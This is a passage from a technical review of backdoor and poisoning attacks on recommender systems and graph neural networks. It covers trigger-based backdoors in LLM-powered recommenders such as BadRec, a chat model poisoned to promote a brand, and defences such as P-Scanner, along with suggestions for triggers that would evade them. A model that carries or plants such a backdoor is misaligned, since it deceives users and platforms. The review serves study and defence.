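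It is also unclear what the hit rate measures. Li and colleagues define it as the share of the top 20 items that the user has interacted with. An average Gowalla user has 34 interactions, about seven of them in the test set, so even a perfect recommender could fill only about 34% of the 20 places with test items. Yet the clean model scores 53%. Either the measure also counts interactions from the training data, or it is the share of users with at least one match.

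If one match is enough, the measure is lenient, because a target user could lose half of the list to the attacker's items and still count as a hit. An average over all users can also hide harm to a small group. The 3.3-point fall on Gowalla might be spread evenly or come from a 33-point fall among a tenth of the users. Li and colleagues don't report how many target users there were.

### One trigger or twenty

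For comparison, Li and colleagues also gave every target item its own fake user, which they linked to between 0 and 20 fake items. Larger triggers filled slightly more places but clearly reduced the quality of other recommendations. Even the smallest of these separate triggers did substantial damage. (The preprint describes this test on four datasets, whereas the version that Li and colleagues published at the IJCAI conference shows only Yelp and Gowalla.)

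They explain the damage by the larger amount of false information that spreads through the graph. LightGCN's formula only partly supports this explanation. The trigger influences a real buyer through the item, so the effect on the buyer depends on how far the item has moved. A buyer with 34 interactions, one of them with a target item, shifts by about 0.005 whether one fake user with a vector of length 54 moved 20 items or 20 fake users with vectors of length 12 moved one item each. The additional damage may instead come from the fake items, from triggers that move the items further than necessary, or from training with many generated users at once.

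### Would a clean model respond too?

The exposure figures show that the backdoor is dormant before the attack. On Gowalla, the candidate items' exposure was 7.7% in the clean model and 7.2% in the backdoored model without the trigger. If this is the same measure as the share of places filled, the trigger raised it to 92%. Li and colleagues don't report what happens when the fake user is added to a clean model.

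This control is especially important for LightGCN. A classifier with nonlinear layers can learn to respond strongly to a particular pattern and ignore others. LightGCN has no such layers, and an item's vector moves in proportion to the fake user's vector whether or not the model's training was poisoned. An attacker who knows a clean model's vectors could average those of the target users, multiply the result by a large number and use it as the fake user's vector. The target items would then rise for every user whose vector lies within 90 degrees of that average.

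Such an attack would be evasion. If the clean model also gave 90% of the places to the target items, only about 2.5 points of the success would require both poisoning and trigger. Joint training may still help by arranging the vectors so that a smaller shift is enough or so that fewer outsiders see the items. Testing the clean model with the same fake user, or with a fake user optimised for that model, would show how much joint training helps.

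### The same trigger on another model

Li and colleagues' attack, SNT-BA, adds two terms to the training loss, and they measure its success on the model trained that way. This conflicts with their description of LightGCN as a surrogate model and their statement that backdoor attacks leave the original training procedure unchanged. The shilling attackers in the comparison, including AutoAttack's, can only add fake users and interactions. SNT-BA outperforms AutoAttack with one fake user against thousands, but its attacker also controls the training.

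There is a mathematical reason to expect trouble on a separately trained victim. Scores in LightGCN are inner products, which stay the same if all vectors turn by the same angle:

$$(Qe_u)^T (Qe_i) = e_u^T e_i$$

Here Q is any rotation. Message passing and the BPR loss don't depend on the rotation either, so two training runs can produce equally good models whose vectors point in different directions. Suppose a target user has the vector (1, 0) in the attacker's model and the fake user has (54, 0). In a victim model that differs only by a quarter turn, the target user has (0, 1). The inner product with the fake user's vector drops from 54 to 0, so the trigger no longer moves the target items towards the target user.

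The attacker would have to recompute the vector from the victim's own item vectors. Even then, there would be a mismatch, because the generator was trained on vectors in the attacker's coordinates. The new-user problem is a further obstacle.

Shilling attacks avoid the problem of coordinates because the victim model learns the fake users' vectors, but they also become weaker when the victim differs from the surrogate model. In *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran an earlier attack, RevAdv, on a film dataset with a matrix-factorisation model (WRMF) as the surrogate. The attack raised the target items' hit rate by 32% when the victim was also WRMF, but by only 22% on LightGCN and 16% and 18% on two other models.

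Their remedy is to optimise the fake users against a slightly altered surrogate. After training the surrogate's parameters θ on the real data $R^r$ and the fake data $R^f$, the attacker looks for the small change Δ that hurts the attack most, then improves the fake data against that worse case:

$$\min_{R^f}\ \max_{\lVert\Delta\rVert \le \epsilon} L_{atk}(\theta^* + \Delta), \qquad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} L_{rec}(\theta;\, R^r, R^f)$$

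Xie and colleagues report that this makes attacks transfer significantly better on three datasets. The method is somewhat loosely connected to its goal, because small changes to one model's parameters don't turn it into a model with a different design. For SNT-BA, a small Δ would not be enough to rotate all the vectors by 90 degrees.

### One fake user with no control over training

*Single-User Injection for Invisible Shilling Attack against Recommender Systems* (Huang and Li, 2023), from two years before SNT-BA, gives a better idea of what a single account can do. Its shilling attack, SUI-Attack, adds one fake user to the training data. The attacker can read the interaction data but doesn't know the victim's model. Li and colleagues don't include SUI-Attack among their baselines, although it is the closest match for their claim that one fake user is enough.

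SUI-Attack chooses up to 50 items for the fake user. It considers items that real users have bought together with the target item, plus some popular ones that make the account look ordinary. A small GNN generates a profile of ten statistics for the fake user, such as how many popular items it has rated, and the attack favours items whose own statistics are similar to this profile. Its loss compares the target item t with the entire catalogue:

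$$L_{adv} = -\sum_{u} \ln \frac{\exp(\hat{y}_{ut})}{\sum_j \exp(\hat{y}_{uj})}$$

As with BPR, raising all scores by the same amount does not change the loss. Every competing item contributes to this loss, and the highest-scoring ones contribute most, whereas $L_{trigger}$ compares the target items only with sampled candidates.

The results for LightGCN give the share of all users who had a target item in their top 50:

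| Dataset | Users | Items | One fake user | Best other attack with one fake user | SUI-Attack with 50 fake users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and home improvement | 1,208 | 8,491 | 2.3% | 0% | 3.4% |
| Automotive | 2,928 | 1,835 | 16.2% | 4.7% | 19.1% |
| Last.fm (music) | 1,892 | 12,523 | 26.6% | 9.1% | 37.6% |

These rates are far below the 99% to 100% of SNT-BA, even though the conditions were easier. The lists were five times as long, and the fake user was added to 2,928 users instead of 29,858, so it made up a larger share of the data. An item chosen at random would already be in the top 50 for 2.7% of the users in the automotive data. The comparison isn't exact, because Huang and Li tried to reach all users and SNT-BA targeted only a selected group. But a gap this large suggests that most of SNT-BA's success comes from control over the training and the fake user's vector rather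 than from the account itself.

### Defences and later work

Li and colleagues test no defence and leave detection to future work. In *Trust-GRS*, Mu, Liu and colleagues propose a training framework that protects graph recommenders from fake profiles, but SNT-BA's attacker runs the training and could omit the framework.

No replication of SNT-BA seems to have appeared by December 2026. The closest later attack is probably *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which is modelled on backdoors in image classifiers. Its "trigger" is an item that is easy to promote to the target users. The attacker looks for such an item, then creates fake users who interact with both it and the target item. The recommender learns to associate the two, so promoting the trigger item also helps the target item.

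The attacker chooses an item by running one round of optimisation on a substitute model for each candidate and picking the candidate whose attack loss falls most. The attacker needs only part of the platform's data and fake accounts equal to 0.05% (three accounts in a dataset of 6,000 users) or 0.1% of its users.

IndirectAD has small effects. On Amazon book data with 0.1% fake users, the target item appeared in the top 20 recommendations for 1.14% of target users, compared with none for the closest rival attack. With 0.05% fake users, the share was 0.38%. These figures are for WRMF, and the other two models attacked were autoencoders, so Mao and colleagues did not test a graph recommender. IndirectAD is a shilling attack rather than a backdoor, because the attacker adds nothing after training.

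## Backdoors in pre-trained, federated and language-model recommenders

Other researchers have published attacks on recommenders that use a user's group or a product's title as the trigger instead of a fake user. Some attacks called "backdoors" have no trigger. The test for a backdoor is still whether the effect needs both the poisoned model and the trigger, and whether the attacker can present the trigger at will.

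### False ratings in a federated recommender

In *Turning Privacy-preserving Mechanisms against Federated Learning*, Arazzi, Conti and colleagues (2023) attacked FeSoG, a GNN recommender trained across users' devices by federated learning. FeSoG predicts the rating a user would give an item. Each device holds one user's ratings and social links, downloads vectors from a table on the server, and sends back gradients, which the server uses to update the model.

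Gradients can reveal which items a user has rated, because only those items' vectors would need to change. Each device therefore adds a few items that its user hasn't rated, labels them with the ratings its own model predicts, and trains on them along with the rated ones. It also limits the size of the gradients and adds random noise to them.

A malicious device puts the target items in the places meant for these extra items. It pairs them with the target user's vector instead of its own user's, and labels them with a false rating r\*. If I is the set of items that its own user u has rated, F the set of target items and t the target user, the device minimises

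$$L = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i \in I}(\hat{r}_{ui} - r_{ui})^2 + \sum_{f \in F}(\hat{r}_{tf} - r^*)^2}{|I| + |F|}}$$

The predicted rating is an inner product, as in LightGCN. Suppose the target user's vector is (1, 0.5) and the target item's is (1, 1), so the prediction is 1.5, and the attacker wants a 5. One training step on the squared error with a step size of 0.01 moves the vectors to (1.07, 0.57) and (1.07, 1.035), which raises the prediction to 1.73. This example ignores FeSoG's attention layer and the noise. All the malicious devices use the same user, items and rating, so their steps add up.

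The server can't easily reject gradients for items a user never rated, because honest devices send them too. Arazzi and colleagues tested four defences that look for suspicious updates. Krum keeps the updates closest to the others, and TrimmedMean drops extreme values for each parameter. FoolsGold gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble each other over time, and FLAME clusters the updates, limits their size and adds noise. The attack did equally well against all four. Arazzi and colleagues argue that FeSoG already limits the gradients and adds noise to them, which keeps the malicious ones close to the honest ones.

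The attack may need many devices. In the same paper's experiments on ruining the model's accuracy, the attacker controlled 30% of the clients by default, and the paper gives no separate figure for the backdoor experiments. In the dataset from the review site Epinions, 30% of the 18,069 users would be about 5,400 accounts.

### What "93% of cases" counts

The abstract's figure of "fully effective backdoors in 93% of cases" is the average of three success rates: 80% on the film site Filmtrust and 100% on the shopping sites Ciao and Epinions. Without an attack, the rates were 20%, 20% and 30%. For each dataset, the researchers picked one target user at random and drew target items in groups of ten.

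An attack succeeds if the difference between the predicted rating and the attacker's false rating is smaller than the model's typical error on real ratings. This standard is loose when the model is inaccurate. On Ciao, the root mean squared error was about 2.2 on a five-point scale, so a prediction of 3 would count as a success if the attacker wanted a 5.

Another experiment in the same paper is more convincing. Arazzi and colleagues took the ten items that a clean model rated lowest for the target user and tried to push their ratings above a threshold for recommendation. On Ciao and Epinions, all ten passed even when the threshold was 90% of the maximum rating. On Filmtrust, only 30% passed at that level, although all ten passed at the lower thresholds. The attack also pushed the user's ten highest-rated items below a low threshold. Accuracy on other ratings hardly changed.

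This recommender suggests every item above a threshold, so, as in link prediction, a target item doesn't have to beat its rivals.

### Who was first?

The attacker adds nothing after training. The target user gets the false ratings from then on, and the attacker can't turn them off or move them to another user without poisoning the model again. By the test above, this is targeted poisoning rather than a backdoor.

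Li and colleagues say that SNT-BA was, to the best of their knowledge, the first backdoor attack on graph recommenders. They don't cite Arazzi and colleagues, who had attacked a federated GNN recommender two years earlier in what they called "Backdoor Mode". If any hidden, targeted behaviour counts as a backdoor, Li and colleagues' claim is wrong. But their own definition requires a trigger, which the federated attack lacks. SNT-BA can reasonably be called the first attack on a graph recommender designed around a trigger that the attacker inserts later, though it is still an open question whether SNT-BA itself meets the definition.

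Later work on federated recommenders also uses the word "backdoor" inconsistently. *DARTS* (2025) describes its attack, which mixes clean and poisoned gradients, as a backdoor, but the attack aims to promote an item on arbitrary inputs, so a trigger would serve no purpose. *Spattack* (2025) promotes items to one subgroup of users while trying not to affect the rest, and calls this poisoning. The attacker must first estimate the subgroup's vectors from items those users are likely to want.

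### A provider that changes the next click

*Attacking Pre-trained Recommendation* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack by a company that trains a recommender and supplies it to a smaller platform. The model, SASRec, is a transformer that predicts the next item a user will click from the sequence of items they have already clicked. The two companies sell the same items but share no users or data.

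The provider plants the attack by changing the items that the model is trained to predict in its own training data. Suppose a user clicked on a tent, a stove and then a sleeping bag. With 50% probability, the provider replaces the sleeping bag with a random target item from the same category. The earlier clicks stay real, so the false example looks natural, and the model learns to suggest target items where a similar item would have been a good suggestion.

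To attack one group, such as men, the provider changes only that group's data. This works poorly if the model's only input is clicks, because it must then infer the group from shopping habits. Wu and colleagues therefore use prompt tuning, in which the platform keeps the pre-trained model fixed and trains a small generator. The generator turns a user's profile, such as age and gender, into a few vectors that go in front of the click history and identify the user's group.

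The difficulty for the attacker is that the platform trains the generator later, on private data. Wu and colleagues get around this in three steps:

1. The provider trains a clean model.
2. It freezes the model and trains a prompt generator on its own users, to imitate what the platform will do.
3. It freezes the generator and trains the model further on the poisoned data, so that the model learns to connect the group's prompts with the target items.

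The attack relies on the platform's prompts resembling the imitation.

### Checking the units

In the attack on all users of CIKM, an e-commerce dataset from Alibaba, the target items' HIT@5 rises from 0.002 to 0.649 and is still 0.456 after the platform fine-tunes the model. Wu and colleagues give no unit. The same table has a value of 1.323 for the top ten, which is impossible for a proportion, so readers cannot assume that 0.649 means 65% of users.

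The figures make sense as percentages per target item. If the 300 target items filled all five places for every user, the average item would appear for 5/300 of the users, or 1.67%. The limit for ten places is 3.33%. The highest values in the paper are 1.649 and 3.303, just below these limits. A HIT@5 of 0.649 therefore means target items fill, on average, 0.649% × 300, or about 1.9, of the five places. After fine-tuning they still fill about 1.4.

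Wu and colleagues stress that exposure grew by a factor of several hundred, but a random item among 130,000 has almost no exposure to begin with, so two places out of five is the more useful measure of harm. The table converts the group attacks in the same way. These attacks target men on CIKM and users aged 20 to 30 on AliEC, another e-commerce dataset.

| Places out of five filled by target items | CIKM: target group | CIKM: others | AliEC: target group | AliEC: others |
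|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement, model used as supplied | 2.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Replacement, then fine-tuning | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Prompts supplied by the attacker | 4.3 | 0.2 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| Three-step attack, platform tunes its own prompts | 2.2 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

Fine-tuning nearly removed the group attack on CIKM but had no effect on AliEC, possibly because the platform had 200,000 clicks to train on in CIKM and only 30,000 in AliEC. Fine-tuning also removed much less of the attack on all users of CIKM, so the researchers' description of it as a relatively good defence holds only in some cases.

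The three-step attack is impressive given that the attacker never sees the platform's data or prompts. However, one of the results reported for attacker-supplied prompts must be wrong, because the top-ten rate for users outside the target group on CIKM is lower than the top-five rate. The paper reports that the poisoned models were six to eight times as accurate as a model trained only on the platform's small dataset, but not how much accuracy they lost compared with a clean pre-trained model.

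### Group membership as a trigger

The attack on all users has no trigger. In the group attack, group membership serves as the trigger, and most of the effect requires both the poisoned model and the right group. For the three-step attack on CIKM, the interaction I is 0.725 − 0.064 − 0.002 + 0.002 = 0.661%, which accounts for 2.0 of the 2.2 places.

But male users already have this trigger in their profiles, so the attack affects them continuously without the attacker presenting it. An attacker could change the gender in their own profile, but that would change only their own recommendations. The most similar graph attack is the semantic backdoor triggered by bromine atoms, although there the attacker can choose which molecule to submit.

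A platform can't inspect the provider's training data, so Wu and colleagues propose comparing the provider's model with a small model that the platform trains on its own data. The platform measures how often each item reaches the top 5, 10, 50 and 100 in both models. K-means then sorts the items into two clusters by the differences, and one cluster should contain the promoted items.

The method works poorly. Against the attack on all CIKM users, it found 120 of the 300 target items (40%) and raised about 93 false alarms, a precision of 56%. Against the three-step attack, it found 12 targets on CIKM, with about 88 false alarms, and none on AliEC. The pre-trained model is much better than the local one, so their outputs probably differ on thousands of non-target items as well.

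### A few characters in a title

*Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations* (Ning, Fan and Li, 2025) describes an attack much closer to an ordinary backdoor. The target is a recommender built on a language model, which receives a user's history and a list of candidates as text. In one example, the user has watched *Titanic* and *Roman Holiday*, and the model picks *Waterloo Bridge* from the candidates. When the attacker adds a short string to the title of *Braveheart*, the model picks *Braveheart* instead.

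In BadRec, the attacker plants this behaviour by adding the trigger to several item titles and creating fake users who choose those items. The fake users' histories are random or copied from real users, so they don't explain the choice. The poisoned examples share only the trigger, so the model learns to recommend items whose titles contain it, regardless of the user's taste.

Ning and colleagues tried three triggers: the characters "U+0D2E", the word "Ethereal" and the sentence "Dreams dance in moonlight's embrace". They placed each at the end of an item's title or at a random point in it. They mainly attacked LLaRA, which combines titles with item vectors from a conventional recommender, and poisoned 1% of its training examples. The data came from LastFM (music), ML1M (films) and STEAM (games).

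The attack success rate (ASR) was between 96% and 100% in all 18 combinations. A clean model picked the item with the trigger in at most 7.4% of cases, so the trigger alone has little effect. Accuracy on clean lists, measured by how often the model's one choice was right, did not fall with poisoning and was often a few points higher. These differences are too small to mean much, since the reported percentages imply test sets of only about 122 users on LastFM and 95 on ML1M.

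BadRec also worked on TALLRec, which answers "yes" or "no" to whether a user will like an item. The researchers poisoned one of the 16 training examples, so the often-quoted 1% poisoning rate doesn't apply to this model.

This attack passes both parts of the test. On LastFM, with the trigger characters at the end of the title, the ASR was 99.2% for the poisoned model and 7.4% for the clean one. Without a trigger, a randomly chosen candidate has about the same chance of being picked by either model, because each picks one item per list, so I is roughly 92 percentage points. Sellers write their own titles, so they can add the trigger at any time. Ning and colleagues imagine an employee who plants the backdoor and sells the string to retailers.

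These experiments differ from a real shop because the researchers put the trigger on an item that was already among the candidates. A shop with a million products needs a separate program to choose the candidates, and the trigger has no effect on an item that this program leaves out. A common word is also a risky trigger, since any genuine product called "Ethereal" would appear in everybody's recommendations.

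### Scanning the titles

The same paper proposes a defence, P-Scanner, in which a second language model checks every title and removes items that seem to contain a trigger. The scanner trains on Netflix film titles with artificial triggers added. The triggers start as random tokens, which another language model rewrites into more natural text. That model gets feedback on which triggers the scanner missed and learns to produce more like them, so the scanner's training gradually becomes harder.

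Ning and colleagues compared P-Scanner with seven other defences. The table gives the ranges for P-Scanner and two of the others over the three datasets and both trigger positions. STRIP changes the user's history and checks whether the recommendation stays suspiciously constant. The paraphraser rewrites every title.

| Defence | ASR, characters | ASR, word | ASR, sentence | Change in clean accuracy, character-trigger models |
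|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96–100% | 98–100% | 98–100% | – |
| STRIP | 46–85% | 56–82% | 37–82% | from +3 to −5 points |
| Paraphraser | 2–10% | 43–86% | 13–56% | −11 to −22 points |
| P-Scanner | 0–0.1% | 15–52% | 0–9% | −2 to −9 points |

P-Scanner is clearly the best of these, but it still misses a single plausible word fairly often. It looks for text that doesn't fit the title, and "Ethereal" could easily belong in the title of a song or a game. An attacker who had read the paper would choose something even more ordinary, such as "Deluxe Edition", and the experiments don't test phrases like that. The lost accuracy also harms honest sellers, because every false alarm removes one of their products. Instructing the recommender to watch for altered titles had almost no effect.

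*Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still lists triggers in item descriptions as a threat and calls for better protection against backdoors in these systems. Users can also type the trigger themselves without knowing it. *AutoBackdoor* (2025) poisons a chat model so that it recommends a chosen brand, such as McDonald's, when someone asks about fast food.

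### A popular product as the trigger

*AlignPoison* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026), the most recent successor, attacks generative recommenders, which give each item a code of a few tokens and produce the next item's code one token at a time. The attacker can add fake histories and query the recommender, but can't edit item titles. Each fake history ends with a popular item followed by the target item. After retraining, the model should suggest the target to real users who have just bought the popular item.

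Most of the attack's effect comes from pairing the popular item with the target. With 1% fake histories made of random items and the target, the target's presence in the top ten rose by 0.1 percentage points on a dataset of industrial products. It rose by 43.3 points when the attacker put the popular item just before the target. These figures subtract the clean model's rate on the same histories, a control missing from SNT-BA.

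AlignPoison also chooses the items that come before the popular one, using short sequences of widely recommended items after which the clean model already ranks the popular item highly. This raised the gain on industrial products to 52.4 points, but on office products only from 33.5 to 33.9. It helped more with half as many fake histories, raising the gain on industrial products from 19.9 to 36.7 points. A shilling detector set to flag 1% of honest users caught at most 1.2% of the fake ones, about as well as flagging accounts at random.

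As with Wu and colleagues' user groups, the attacker has to wait for the trigger to appear, because a seller can't add a caliper to a stranger's purchase history. If the caliper is popular enough, though, many users will buy one.

### What a graph recommender shares with these systems

The federated attack already works on a GNN. It relies on the extra items in FeSoG's training and on clients' access to the target user's vector, and does not need click order or text. A graph recommender trained centrally can't be attacked this way, although fake users can still add false interactions.

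In a graph recommender, the provider could replace an edge between a user and an item instead of the next click. But LightGCN's parameters are no use to another platform, so the provider would need a model that computes vectors from features. If those features included age or gender, belonging to a group could act as a trigger, much as it does in the prompts.

A plain user-item graph doesn't record the order of purchases, so it can't distinguish a popular item at the end of a user's history from one bought earlier. In LightGCN, a user's latest purchase is one of perhaps 34 and has no special role. A false association between the popular item and the target can still promote the target, as in IndirectAD, but the effect would be spread across everyone who ever bought the popular item.

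The title trigger looks like the most promising idea to borrow. LightGCN doesn't take titles as input, but many graph recommenders could compute an item's starting vector from its text. In a three-layer model that averages its layers as LightGCN does, the starting vector makes up a quarter of the item's final vector. To close the gap of 0.3 in the SNT-BA example, the trigger would have to move the starting vector by only 1.2 in the right direction, whereas the fake user needed a vector of length 54. The seller controls the text, so the attack would also avoid the problem of giving a new user a vector. A text encoder is also nonlinear, so it can learn to react to one particular string. None of the papers above tests this combination.

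## Detecting triggers and limiting their effect

Some defences, such as the chemical checks on molecules and the scanner for product titles, reject a suspicious input before it reaches the model. Most other defences against graph backdoors protect node classifiers by searching one large graph for suspicious nodes, usually by comparing node features. But a whole-graph classifier has labels for graphs instead of nodes, and many graphs have no node features to compare.

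### Pruning dissimilar edges

The simplest node-level defence prunes the edges whose endpoints have the least similar features. Pan and Chen tested it on four node-classification datasets in *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (2026). Pruning cut the attack success rate (ASR) of GTA to 22% or less, but the ASR of UGBA, whose triggers resemble the nodes they attach to, stayed above 92%. SPEAR's ASR stayed above 95% because the attack changes only node features and adds no edges to prune.

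Pruning is less effective on whole graphs. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning is Not Fine*, tested it against GTA on four datasets. On PROTEINS, the ASR rose from 95.5% to 97.1% after pruning, while clean accuracy fell from 73% to 41%, which is worse than guessing on a two-class task. On AIDS and Fingerprint, the ASR stayed above 96% and accuracy fell by 30 to 39 percentage points. Pruning helped only on COLLAB, where it cut the ASR from 92% to 10% but lowered accuracy by 17 points.

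Pruning relies on real neighbours being similar, but neighbouring atoms in a molecule often differ. A rule that deletes edges between dissimilar nodes would delete the bond between a carbon atom and an oxygen atom, removing much of the information that distinguishes one molecule from another.

When a graph has no node features, researchers often use each node's degree as its only feature. Cosine similarity is then useless to the defender, because any two positive numbers have a similarity of 1. If the model instead encodes each possible degree as a separate yes-or-no entry, the similarity is 1 between nodes of equal degree and 0 otherwise, so pruning would delete most of the real edges as well.

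LightGCN has no features either. A platform could compare the learned vectors of a user and an item by cosine similarity, but this measure ignores vector length. Pruning would therefore miss a fake user whose vector is unusually long but points in a plausible direction.

### Voting over random samples of a graph

Zhang and colleagues adapted a defence called randomized subsampling, which doesn't need features. The defender makes many copies of a test graph. In each copy, the defender keeps a random 10% of the node pairs as they are, linked or not, and deletes any edges between the other pairs. The classifier labels every copy, and the defender uses the most common label. If the trigger is small, most copies keep none of the pairs it changed.

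This gives a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that no trigger up to a certain size can change the result. Suppose the graph has s node pairs, each copy keeps z of them, and the attacker changes R. The share of copies that miss every changed pair is

$$q = \binom{s-R}{z} \Big/ \binom{s}{z}$$

The classifier gives these copies the same labels as before. If the winning label had a share p of the votes, the attacker can therefore take away at most 1 − q. The label keeps its majority if p − (1 − q) > 0.5, or

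$$q > 1.5 - p$$

The average Twitter graph has about 63 nodes, which form 1,953 pairs, so each copy keeps 196 of them. Even if every copy gets the same label (p = 1), q must stay above 50%.

| Nodes in the trigger | Pairs it can change | Copies that contain none of them |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 73% |
| 4 | 6 | 53% |
| 5 | 10 | 35% |
| 13 | 78 | 0.02% |

The guarantee covers up to six changed pairs, because with seven the share of untouched copies falls to 48%. Four nodes form six pairs, so the guarantee covers a four-node trigger, but the attack uses 13 nodes by default. Those 13 nodes form 78 pairs, some of which already match the trigger. At the densities of the trigger and the Twitter graphs, the attack changes about 38 pairs on average, which leaves only 2% of the copies untouched.

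In practice the limit is slightly lower because the defender estimates p from a finite number of copies. Zhang and colleagues used 100 copies and a confidence level of 99.9%. If all 100 agree, the lower bound on p is 0.933, so q must exceed 56.7%. The guarantee then covers five pairs, which is enough for a trigger of three nodes.

A larger graph barely raises the limit, which depends almost entirely on the share of node pairs that each copy keeps. When each copy keeps 10%, the limit never exceeds six pairs. Keeping only 1% would raise it to 66 pairs in a 63-node graph, enough to cover a 12-node trigger, but each copy would then contain only about ten of the graph's 1,000 edges.

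The certificate describes the worst case, and the defence can also work without a guarantee. On Twitter, it lowered the ASR by 39 points when the trigger had 20% as many nodes as the average graph, and accuracy on clean graphs fell by only two points. For triggers of 30%, the ASR fell by less than one point. (A separate comparison in the same paper gives an ASR of 35% for the smaller trigger, which would be a drop of 47 points from the 82% in the main experiments.)

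The classifier must also train on subsampled graphs. When Zhang and colleagues applied the vote to a backdoored model trained on complete graphs, the ASR was 97% and clean accuracy was only 43%. A customer who receives a finished model therefore can't simply add the vote to it.

They also tried to find the trigger by searching for an unusually dense part of the graph. They gave the search program the number of nodes in the trigger, but it found the trigger in only 13% of the Bitcoin graphs, 5% of the Twitter graphs and 2% of the COLLAB graphs. Removing the dense parts it found left the ASR at 71–77% and reduced clean accuracy to 53–59%.

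### Noise and fine-pruning against several triggers

Khan and colleagues tested BadImplant against two defences, using models with three triggers. The first, which they call randomized smoothing, also takes a vote over 100 altered copies of each graph. But it adds random noise to the node features instead of removing edges, and they don't compute a certificate.

On MNIST, the average ASR stayed above 90% even when the noise was strong enough to lower clean accuracy from 90% to 60%. It was still about 80% on CIFAR-10 when accuracy had fallen to roughly half, and on ENZYMES when accuracy had fallen to 35%.

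On the two Reddit datasets, the ASR stayed at about 99% at every noise level, and clean accuracy fell by less than five points. These datasets are a weak test of adding noise because node degree is their only feature. Trigger nodes have about five more neighbours than typical nodes, and the noise had a standard deviation of at most 0.8, so it rarely hides the difference if the model takes unscaled degrees as input. Subsampling could do better because it would remove most of the trigger's edges. However, the certificate wouldn't apply as it stands, since BadImplant adds nodes and the certificate covers only changes between pairs of existing nodes.

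The second defence, fine-pruning, trains the model further on clean graphs (here 5% to 10% of the dataset) and then removes neurons that clean graphs barely activate, since some of these may respond only to the trigger. On MNIST, the average ASR still exceeded 90% after clean accuracy had dropped from 90% to below 40%. On the other four datasets, the average ASR stayed above 80% while clean accuracy fell to about 38% on CIFAR-10, below 35% on ENZYMES and half its original level on Reddit.

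An average ASR of 80% means the model must still be distinguishing the triggers, even though it has lost much of its accuracy on its real task. A model that gave every graph the same label would hit at most one of the three targets, for an average ASR of at most 33%.

### Explaining the training graphs

A defender who has the training data can try to remove the poisoned graphs. In *Identifying Backdoored Graphs in Graph Neural Network Training*, Downer, Wang and Wang (2024) assume that the trigger explains the model's prediction on a poisoned graph, so they run GNNExplainer on every training graph.

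The explanatory subgraph often contains only part of the trigger, along with ordinary nodes. The researchers therefore don't try to recognise the trigger itself, but compute seven measures, six of them from the explanation:

| Measure | What it records | Expected for a poisoned graph |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction confidence | Highest class probability when the model sees only the explanatory subgraph | Higher |
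| Explainability score | How much the prediction depends on the subgraph rather than on the rest | Higher |
| Connectivity | How closely the subgraph's nodes are linked in the original graph | Higher |
| Degree variance | Variation in degree across the whole graph | Higher |
| Subgraph degree variance | Variation in degree within the subgraph | Higher |
| Elbow | Step at which the explainer's loss falls most sharply | Earlier |
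| Curvature | How low the loss is at that step | Higher |

The last two expectations reverse for small triggers, so the method instead uses how far those two values are from the clean average. The defender needs a set of graphs known to be clean (50 in the examples shown) and sets each threshold so that about a quarter of them exceed it. A training graph counts as poisoned if it exceeds a chosen number of thresholds.

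Downer and colleagues poisoned 20% of the training graphs on up to six datasets and report the F1 score, which is high only if the detector finds most poisoned graphs and raises few false alarms. The table gives their average scores with the number of thresholds that worked best. It also includes two earlier detectors, ES, which uses only an explainability score, and XGBD, which checks the model's loss on the explanatory subgraph.

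| Attack | Thresholds required | F1 | ES | XGBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random subgraph | 3 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Random subgraph, truthful labels | 1 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Random subgraph on least important nodes | 2 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Motif-Backdoor | 1 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| TRAP | 2 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| Trigger designed to evade GNNExplainer | 2 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.39 |

Defenders don't know which attack to expect, so the researchers recommend requiring two thresholds throughout. This gives averages between 0.71 and 0.80, still better than both older detectors. For the last attack in the table, they trained a generator to add edges to which the explainer gives low importance, and the detector's performance fell surprisingly little. Problems with GTA's source code kept them from testing that attack.

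However, some of these scores are hard to reconcile with the thresholds. If about a quarter of clean graphs pass each threshold, a rule that requires passing only one must flag at least that many. With 20% of the graphs poisoned, at least half of the alarms would then be false, and the F1 score couldn't exceed 0.67 even if the detector found every poisoned graph. Yet the average for truthful labels is 0.83, possibly because the scores come from sets with equal numbers of clean and poisoned graphs. Either way, false alarms would be a bigger problem at the 5% poisoning rate that many attacks use. Among 1,000 training graphs, the same rule would flag about 240 clean graphs and at most 50 poisoned ones.

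Finding most of the poisoned graphs may not be enough to stop an attack. In the BadImplant experiments on CIFAR-10, an attacker who poisoned a fifth as many graphs as usual still had an average attack success rate of 99.8%. A detector that removed 80% of the poisoned graphs at random would leave about that many. Downer and colleagues measure how well they find poisoned graphs, but that doesn't show how a model trained on the remaining graphs would behave.

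### Repairing a model with a few clean graphs

A company that buys a finished model has no poisoned training data to inspect, but it can train the model further if it has clean graphs of its own. Zhang, Sun and colleagues tried this on PROTEINS against GTA, whose average ASR had been 94%. With clean graphs equal to 5% of the dataset, the ASR was still 84% for a GCN, 86% for GAT and 42% for GIN. With 20%, it was 63%, 39% and 23%. Clean graphs don't contain the trigger, so training on them does little to directly correct the model's response to it.

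Their own method, GraphNAD, needs only 3% and uses two copies of the model. The defender briefly fine-tunes one copy on the clean graphs, and this copy becomes the teacher. The other copy, the student, then learns to imitate the teacher's intermediate layers as well as to predict the correct labels. The imitation relies on an attention map, which records how strongly each node activates a layer:

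$$\mathcal{A}_v = \frac{\deg(v)}{\max_u \deg(u)} \sum_i |F_{v,i}|^2$$

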